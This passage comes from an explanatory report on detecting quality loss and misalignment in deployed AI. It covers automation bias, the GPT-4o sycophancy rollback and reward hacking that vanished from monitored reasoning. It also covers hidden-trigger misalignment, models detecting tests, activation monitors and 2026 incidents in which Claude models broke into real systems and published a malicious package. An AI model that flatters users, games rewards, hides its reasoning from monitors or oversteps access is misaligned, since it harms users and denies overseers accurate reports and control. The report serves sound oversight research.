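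One of their remedies is to keep using the old score and add the new one to guide treatment of the remaining risk. The new score is then used under the conditions it was trained in, but each update adds another round of treatment, which may be impractical. They also discuss holdouts and explicitly modeling the treatment's effect. They warn that a US Food and Drug Administration proposal to allow model updates with performance monitoring could be seriously flawed if it ignored naive updating.

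In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid and colleagues (2023) estimated these effects by simulating models that predicted death or acute kidney injury, using about 130,000 critical-care admissions from two health systems. After models were retrained once on data that included the effects of treatment, their specificity fell by 9% to 39%. Specificity fell by 8% to 15% when a model predicting death was built after a kidney-injury model had been in use. Using one model can therefore alter the labels a hospital later uses to train a different one. The size of the losses depends on how effective the researchers assumed the treatments to be.

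Recommendation systems have a similar problem with clicks. Users are more likely to click on what a system shows them, so the clicks used to retrain it can reflect its own recommendations rather than users' tastes. In a 2018 simulation by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, retraining on such clicks made users' behaviour more alike without making the recommendations more useful. Showing some items at random would help, much as approving some loans at random helps a lender.

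### Human judges who have seen the AI's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system, and deliberately made some of its suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Radiologists might be more careful when a patient's treatment depends on their answer, but the difference is large enough to matter for anyone who uses AI-assisted grades as labels.

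Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of scans, and reviewers who see its answers correct 46% of its mistakes and accept everything else. The recorded error rate is then 4.6%. If the true rate doubles to 20%, the recorded rate rises to 9.2%, and an alarm set at 10% doesn't go off. More labels of the same kind would not remove this bias, and neither would prediction-powered inference.

An AI system can also influence reviewers who have never used it, if it drafted the records they read. Many doctors now use software that listens to a consultation and writes a draft note. If the draft leaves out a patient's chest pain and the doctor signs it, an audit that compares the draft with the signed note will find no mistake. Counting the doctor's edits would show only the mistakes the doctor noticed.

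An experiment by Shan Chen and colleagues, published in 2024, suggests that AI drafts influence what doctors write. Six radiation oncologists answered simulated messages from cancer patients, on their own and by editing drafts from GPT-4. The content of the edited replies was closer to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies the doctors wrote unaided. The edited replies were therefore less useful as an independent check on GPT-4, though not necessarily worse. A hospital that wants labels from its records should mark which passages AI drafted and, where possible, use evidence that the AI didn't write, such as laboratory results or the recording of the consultation.

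### Blinded and AI-free review

In a blinded review, the reviewer doesn't know what the AI concluded. For a diagnostic model, it could work as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of cases, including cases in which the doctor agreed with the AI.
2. Remove the AI's output and any text it drafted from the case file.
3. Have a reviewer record a diagnosis from the remaining evidence.
4. Compare this diagnosis with the AI's, and send disagreements to a second reviewer who doesn't know which is which.

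The first step matters because a doctor who copies the AI's mistake agrees with it, so a hospital that reviewed only disagreements would miss the mistake. The procedure still misses cases where the first reviewer independently makes the same error as the AI. It also takes more staff time than asking the treating doctor to confirm the AI's answer, because someone has to work through each case again.

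A reviewer has to read a chatbot's answer to judge it, but the operator can hide the model version, the user's rating and any judge model's grade from the reviewer. Before reading the answer, the reviewer can also write down what a good one must contain, which makes them less likely to change their standard because the answer is fluent.

#### The colonoscopy study

Reviewing cases without AI doesn't help if earlier use of AI has changed the reviewers' skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined this possibility at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. It compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 that doctors performed without AI in the three months afterwards. The share in which doctors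 found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

A drop like this could mislead a hospital that uses unaided doctors as its baseline, because whether the AI appears to help depends on when the baseline was measured. In the later period, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%. That was 2.9 points higher than the unaided rate in the same period, a gap that could be due to chance, but 3.1 points lower than the unaided rate before the AI was introduced.

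The study can't establish that AI made the doctors less skilled. It was observational and had no comparison centres without AI, so it couldn't rule out changes in the patients or the doctors' workload between the two periods. The detection rate with AI was also lower than the earlier unaided rate, which would make sense if the later patients had fewer adenomas. Nobody knew how many adenomas the doctors missed. The study followed only 19 doctors, all experienced, for a few months.

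A hospital could check its reviewers more directly by periodically testing them, without AI, on a fixed set of old cases with confirmed answers. Because the cases stay the same, a falling score would suggest that the reviewers had changed. The hospital would need enough cases that reviewers wouldn't remember the answers.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

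OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in its early assessment OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company didn't report an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

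Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different groups of users different versions, the small group given the new one seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. It chose to release the update based on the positive results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

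The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

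OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised that behaviour problems could block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to give more weight to testers' impressions. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give long-term satisfaction more weight. That could help only if people grow tired of the flattery.

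### Why approval can't measure a fault that users like

Suppose users approve of 80% of candid answers and 90% of flattering ones. If an update raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 40%, approval rises from 81% to 84%. Collecting more ratings would only measure the rise more precisely. An A/B test would correctly show that the update caused the rise, but it would still measure approval, which flattery increases.

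We can treat a thumbs-down as a judge's flag for flattery. In this example, its sensitivity is 10% and its false positive rate is 20%, so a flagged answer is less likely to be flattering than an unflagged one. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if these rates stay fixed: (16% − 20%) ÷ (10% − 20%) gives the true share of flattering answers, 40%. But the rates can change. Suppose the share of flattering answers had stayed at 10%, but candid answers had become faster, so that users disliked 16.7% of them instead of 20%. The overall thumbs-down rate would also be 16%, and the correction would wrongly show that flattery had risen to 40%.

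Ratings remain useful for finding faults that people notice and dislike. OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. To monitor flattery, an operator needs reviewers who weren't flattered to label it.

### Training against a monitored signal

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers can monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. They often look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut its developers didn't intend, such as altering a test so that broken code passes. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports that GPT-4o could detect reward hacking in a stronger model, o3-mini, by reading its reasoning. This could be far more effective than checking only the model's actions and outputs.

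Such a monitor can also be used in training, to penalise any reasoning that mentions a hack. In OpenAI's experiments, this improved the model when the training pressure was light. Under stronger pressure, the model kept hacking, but its reasoning no longer revealed it.

Google later produced a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. The run was small and was not part of Argon or any other production model.

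| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted hacking-related terms would have shown a large improvement while the problem was getting worse. The reasoning still revealed most of the hacks, so it remained useful evidence, though weaker than before.

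Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty couldn't apply to the reasoning. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the fall, although there were only a couple of runs. Google could detect the change because it also had evidence of hacking from the solutions themselves.

Some models may be able to keep a hack out of their reasoning without this kind of training. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini models can control what they write in their reasoning better than OpenAI's models can. Gemini 3.1 Pro was especially good at this, but nobody knew that when Google released it because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

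### A separate signal for monitoring

These cases suggest that an operator who trains a system on one signal needs a different signal to monitor it. Training can raise a score by improving the system's quality or by exploiting the scorer's mistakes, so a high score becomes weaker evidence of quality the more strongly the system is trained on it.

Choosing between versions produces a milder form of this effect. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a chatbot, and each score has a standard error of one point. On average, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high. If the company releases that version and retests it on fresh questions, its score will probably fall even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

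Fresh data from the same source can correct for this kind of luck, but not for a consistent bias. If a company trains on half of its users' ratings and monitors with the other half, both halves will be biased towards flattery. A second judge model is little better if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The monitoring signal has to come from a source with different weaknesses, such as blinded experts, program tests or records that the AI didn't influence.

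Keeping monitoring and training signals separate leaves less data for each. Suppose an operator has 2,000 human labels a month and reserves 500 for monitoring. The training team loses a quarter of its labels. At an error rate of 10%, the monitor's margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.3 with all 2,000.

The operator also gives up the most direct way to correct some of the faults it finds. If it sees a plan to cheat in a model's reasoning, it can repair the faulty test or penalise the cheating itself, but it should avoid penalising the reasoning. A model may perform worse if developers don't train its reasoning directly, and the OpenAI paper calls this loss in performance a "monitorability tax".

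New research may help developers find the cause of a fault without training against its symptoms. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, describes how to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. In principle, a company could use this method to find which reward signal was increasing flattery. The company would still need a reliable way to recognise flattery, which users' ratings don't provide.

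The separation can't be complete, because a monitor is useful only if someone acts on its results. If sycophancy tests can block a release, for example, developers have a reason to adjust a model until it passes them. The operator therefore needs to replace some of its tests regularly and keep the new ones from the people who train the model. After a fix, the operator should check the result with labels that nobody used to choose the fix.

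## Detecting quality loss and misaligned behaviour in AI assistants and agents

A hospital can count readmissions, but the operator of a general-purpose chatbot or agent has no single outcome to count. It has to rely on substitutes, which reveal some failures and miss others:

| Substitute | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints and ratings | Faults that users notice and dislike | Faults that users enjoy or can't recognise |
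| Abandoned tasks | Slow, confused or failed work | Wrong answers that satisfied the user |
| Reverted code | Changes that soon broke something | Security holes that nobody has found yet |
| Transcripts graded by a judge model | Bad behaviour visible in the text | Effects outside the log, and mistakes the judge shares |
| Repeated tests | Worse results on known tasks | Tasks and settings that the tests leave out |
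| Internal activity | Tendencies that the text doesn't show | Behaviour with no known internal pattern |

Suppose developers used to undo 3% of an agent's code changes within a week and now undo 4%. The agent may have got worse, or the developers may have started giving it harder tasks. Even if the share had stayed at 3%, the code could have become less secure.

### Three separate faults in Claude Code

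In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to three separate changes:

| In effect | Change | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten long waits | Users who kept the default, which most did |
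| 26 March to 10 April | A bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn instead of once | Sessions that had been idle for more than an hour |
| 16 to 20 April | New standing instructions limited most final answers to 100 words, and text between actions to 25 | Users of three models, including the new Opus 4.7 |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but they could not measure how much users would mind the loss of quality. Anthropic reversed the change when users said they preferred better results.

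The second change was meant to make it cheaper to resume an old session, but it contained a bug. The agent kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users saw repetition and odd choices of tools. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, and the other, which changed how the product displayed reasoning, happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

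Several weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of harm from the third change. During the investigation, staff removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

Anthropic had begun looking into complaints in early March, but at first it couldn't easily tell them from normal variation in user feedback. Its internal use and tests initially didn't reproduce the faults. Two faults were active at once from 26 March to 7 April, and none was active between 10 and 16 April, so comparing quality before and after any single date would have been misleading.

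A fault that affects a small part of traffic barely changes totals across all traffic. Suppose 5% of 100,000 daily sessions go idle for an hour, and a bug doubles their complaint rate from 1% to 2%. Total complaints rise from 1,000 to 1,050, which could easily be chance. Complaints from the 5,000 idle sessions rise from 50 to 100, far more than chance would explain. But to see that increase, the operator would have to count idle sessions separately before knowing that idleness mattered.

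Small drops in test scores are also hard to detect. If a fault lowers an agent's pass rate on test tasks from 60% to 57%, running 500 tasks once on each version measures the difference with a margin of error of about 6 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 2,000 tasks per version. Using the same tasks for both versions narrows the margin, because some of the variation between easy and hard tasks cancels out.

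Anthropic said it would have more staff use the public version of the product, run broad tests for every change to the standing instructions and introduce risky changes gradually. It said it was able to find the faults because users sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. One such example can be more useful than a count of complaints, because engineers can rerun it.

### The September 2025 postmortem

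Anthropic had a similar problem the year before, when three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model were affected, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, each with its own software adjustments, so users of the same model could have very different experiences. The company reported in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and introduced fixes by 12 September.

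Anthropic's tests didn't detect the problem that users were reporting. Anthropic said this was partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A test that checks only the final result would pass an agent that makes an error, notices it and spends ten minutes fixing it. Measuring the number of steps or the time each task takes might reveal the decline sooner.

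Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Engineers had limited access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't read the answers they needed to explain. In 2026 the main obstacle was that staff were using a version of the product that hid the bug. Both times, users noticed the decline before the company's tests detected it.

### Why people often notice first

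The same pattern appears in a much larger set of records. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analysed incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024:

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Monitor-detected incidents that were false alarms | 11.0% | 3.8% |
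| Average time to limit the damage (in undisclosed units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Part of the explanation is what the monitors measured. One monitor in the paper raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. It raises no alarm if a model answers every call promptly but wrongly, because no call fails. Among the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in detail, 10.7% mainly involved low-quality answers. In some cases, faulty chips made a model produce gibberish.

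Many of the services were also new, with 45.9% still in development or preview, and their teams had often adapted monitors designed for other kinds of software. The gap may have narrowed since early 2024. The 38.3% figure covers only recorded incidents, which exclude faults that neither a person nor a monitor noticed, so monitors could have caught less than 61.7% of all faults.

### Measuring rare harms in private conversations

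People seldom complain about some of the most serious failures, such as a bad answer to someone considering suicide. Reading conversations at random would invade users' privacy and find few such cases. Companies can instead classify conversations with AI models and publish only the totals.

OpenAI released estimates of this kind for ChatGPT in October 2025:

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
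|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, plans or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

There were about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the figures considerably because the conversations are rare. For example, if its classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of all users, a third of the 0.15% would be false positives.

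These percentages measure how many people may be in distress, not how often ChatGPT answers them badly. OpenAI worked with clinicians to judge the answers, and the clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of their grades. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced inadequate answers in these areas by 65% to 80%. A relative reduction doesn't show how many bad answers remain, since a 65% fall could take the rate from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. Outside researchers can't check either figure without access to the conversations or to a sample with the identifying details removed.

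### Why clean tests are weak evidence

Developers test for misaligned behaviour by giving a model questions or tasks that might lead it to misbehave. A model can pass every test and still misbehave in situations the tests don't include.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) created such models deliberately in *Conditional misalignment*. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained a poisonous ingredient. All the poisonous recipes were for fish or seafood. They then asked eight general questions, 100 times each, and found no misaligned answers. But when they changed the road trip to a fishing trip in a remark about being bored, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

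Another experiment trained models on a mix of ordinary helpful answers and code with security flaws. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, the rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When the prompt asked for answers as a Python string, which resembled the insecure training data, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2%. A model given further training on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour could pass the standard test, but it still misbehaved when prompts contained cues related to code.

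By the rule of three, finding no misaligned answers in 800 attempts puts an upper limit of about 0.4% on the rate for those eight questions, but no limit on the rate for questions about fishing. Random samples of live traffic would include the trigger, but rarely. If one conversation in 1,000 mentioned fishing and 8.7% of those went wrong, about one conversation in 11,500 would contain a misaligned answer, so a sample of 3,000 would probably contain none.

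The researchers knew which cues to try because they had chosen the training data. Their results suggest that it is risky to treat a clean test score as evidence of how a model will behave on prompts unlike those in the test, especially if the developer knows that some bad examples got into the training data. These small, artificial experiments don't show how many released models have hidden triggers.

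Rao and colleagues note that some models can also detect evaluations, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real. The misbehaviour rate measured in tests would be 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in real use.

Developers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this seems to be a test", but a model may suspect a test without writing that down. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that, during a pre-release audit, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers detected this by translating the model's internal activity into text.

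### Monitoring internal activity

A language model processes text as lists of numbers, called activations. Monitoring them might reveal a problem before it appears in the model's answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on models that became broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong advice about car maintenance.

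They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates activations into patterns called features. The method had three main steps:

1. Run the original and retrained models on the same 44 prompts, and rank about 2.1 million features by how much their activity increased.
2. Strengthen or weaken the top 1,000 features in turn to find those that change how often the model misbehaves.
3. Read the texts that activate these features most strongly, to work out what each one represents.

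One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. In the main comparison, the increase in its activity separated every aligned model from every misaligned one.

The feature also gave an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, its activity rose substantially with only 5% bad data, while the behavioural test still showed 0% misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A separate model trained to cheat on programming tasks also scored 0% on the main test, although the feature was more active than before the training. Other tests confirmed a problem, with the model showing more deception and sabotage of oversight.

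Wang and colleagues also found that training on a few hundred good examples could restore a misaligned model's behaviour on their test. But in later work by Dubiński and colleagues, models that passed a similar test after much more corrective training still misbehaved when prompts resembled the earlier bad training data.

Live monitoring would be harder than this experiment. The researchers already knew what kind of misbehaviour they were looking for, and a judge model could recognise it easily. They also compared models before and after a short period of training, while a commercial model may go through many stages of training between versions. And an active feature doesn't prove that the model has misbehaved, since a legitimate request to write a villain's dialogue might activate the toxic persona.

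Other methods avoid some of these difficulties. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. This method needs no list of behaviours to look for, but the training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the description is true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to detect harmful text without labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels.

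Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's researchers want better tools because written reasoning may become less informative, even without the kind of training penalty that Google accidentally applied. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

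Operators still need labels when they use internal monitors. To measure how often a monitor misses misbehaviour, they need confirmed cases that it could have caught. Confirmed cases of serious misbehaviour are rare, and developers often find them with the same kinds of monitor they want to evaluate.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

In 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

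On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and entered systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by searching its own logs, as it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It began on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified three incidents by the next day, among 141,006 test runs:

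- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library for the Python language. Fifteen real systems installed it.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

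The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so Anthropic took about three months or more to detect it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions. PyPI's security systems had removed the malicious package after about an hour, but Anthropic didn't learn about the upload until it searched its logs in July. The evidence had been available throughout, and the search took a day.

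That AI-assisted search missed a fourth incident, a January run in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Staff found the run in August, in a set the search had overlooked, while they were assembling transcripts for an independent review by the evaluation organisation METR. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to measure how many incidents the scan would miss. A scan that detected only half of such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four. The designers also already knew what these four looked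 like, so the scan may be worse at finding unfamiliar incidents.

The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August, from its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that in that case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

#### Which monitors would have caught them?

Anthropic tested existing monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents. Auto mode, a Claude Code feature, checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out. The offline monitor uses a judge model to read transcripts afterwards, then applies a second filter.

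| Model | Actions auto mode would have denied | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions and would probably have missed the incident |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Would have flagged the incident, mainly because the model wrote that it had caused harm |

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the offline monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. When researchers showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50% of the actions. But the internal research model would probably have gone undetected without its written reasoning. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, though this would produce more false alarms.

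Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three attacks. The company doesn't use them in security tests because they react to any request for an attack, so they would also have stopped the legitimate exercises. Monitors that Anthropic built recently to detect escapes from test environments caught the behaviour reliably. Because they target this kind of failure, that result is little evidence of how well they would detect an unfamiliar kind.

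Anthropic later changed its account of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had said they believed the targets were simulated. In September it concluded that it had relied too heavily on those statements. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and added clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as reckless and the reasoning as biased. A monitor trained with the July explanation as its label would have learned to treat the case as an honest mistake.

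#### Testing for the same behaviour afterwards

Anthropic's pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since built a simulated exercise that could not be solved by permitted means, and counted how often models took a severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

In every harmful run, the model in some way treated the situation as fake, which it was. These rates could therefore overstate the danger in real settings if the models would stop when the victims were real, or understate it because the exercise covers only one kind of incentive to misbehave. Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in ordinary use.

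On 9 October Anthropic reported less serious behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some cases involved US government websites. The company says the known cases had minimal real-world impact, so monitoring based only on harm might have missed them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries systematically collect such near misses, but that AI has no widely adopted system for this.

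### Slow effects on users

Monitors of AI assistants mostly look for a bad answer, a bad action or a suspicious internal pattern. They are poorly suited to detecting harms that build up in users over months. A student might get excellent help with every essay and gradually lose the ability to write one alone. Someone might adopt a false belief after hundreds of conversations that each slightly favoured it. A judge model that graded these conversations one at a time could approve them all.

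Sidhu and colleagues write that AI providers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, and must then rely entirely on reports from the people affected. Those people may not notice a gradual change. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of strong emotional attachment is a useful start, but it covers only what people write in a single week. It can't show whether ChatGPT increased their attachment or whether people who were already lonely used it more.

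To measure such effects, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and test their beliefs or skills without the chatbot. They would also need a comparison group, perhaps randomly chosen users who get a new feature a year later than others. Many people in that group could use another company's chatbot instead, which would make the effect look smaller.

Detecting small effects would require large studies. If a feature reduced people's unaided writing scores by 0.05 standard deviations over a year, researchers would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The company would probably have replaced the model several times by the time the study finished.
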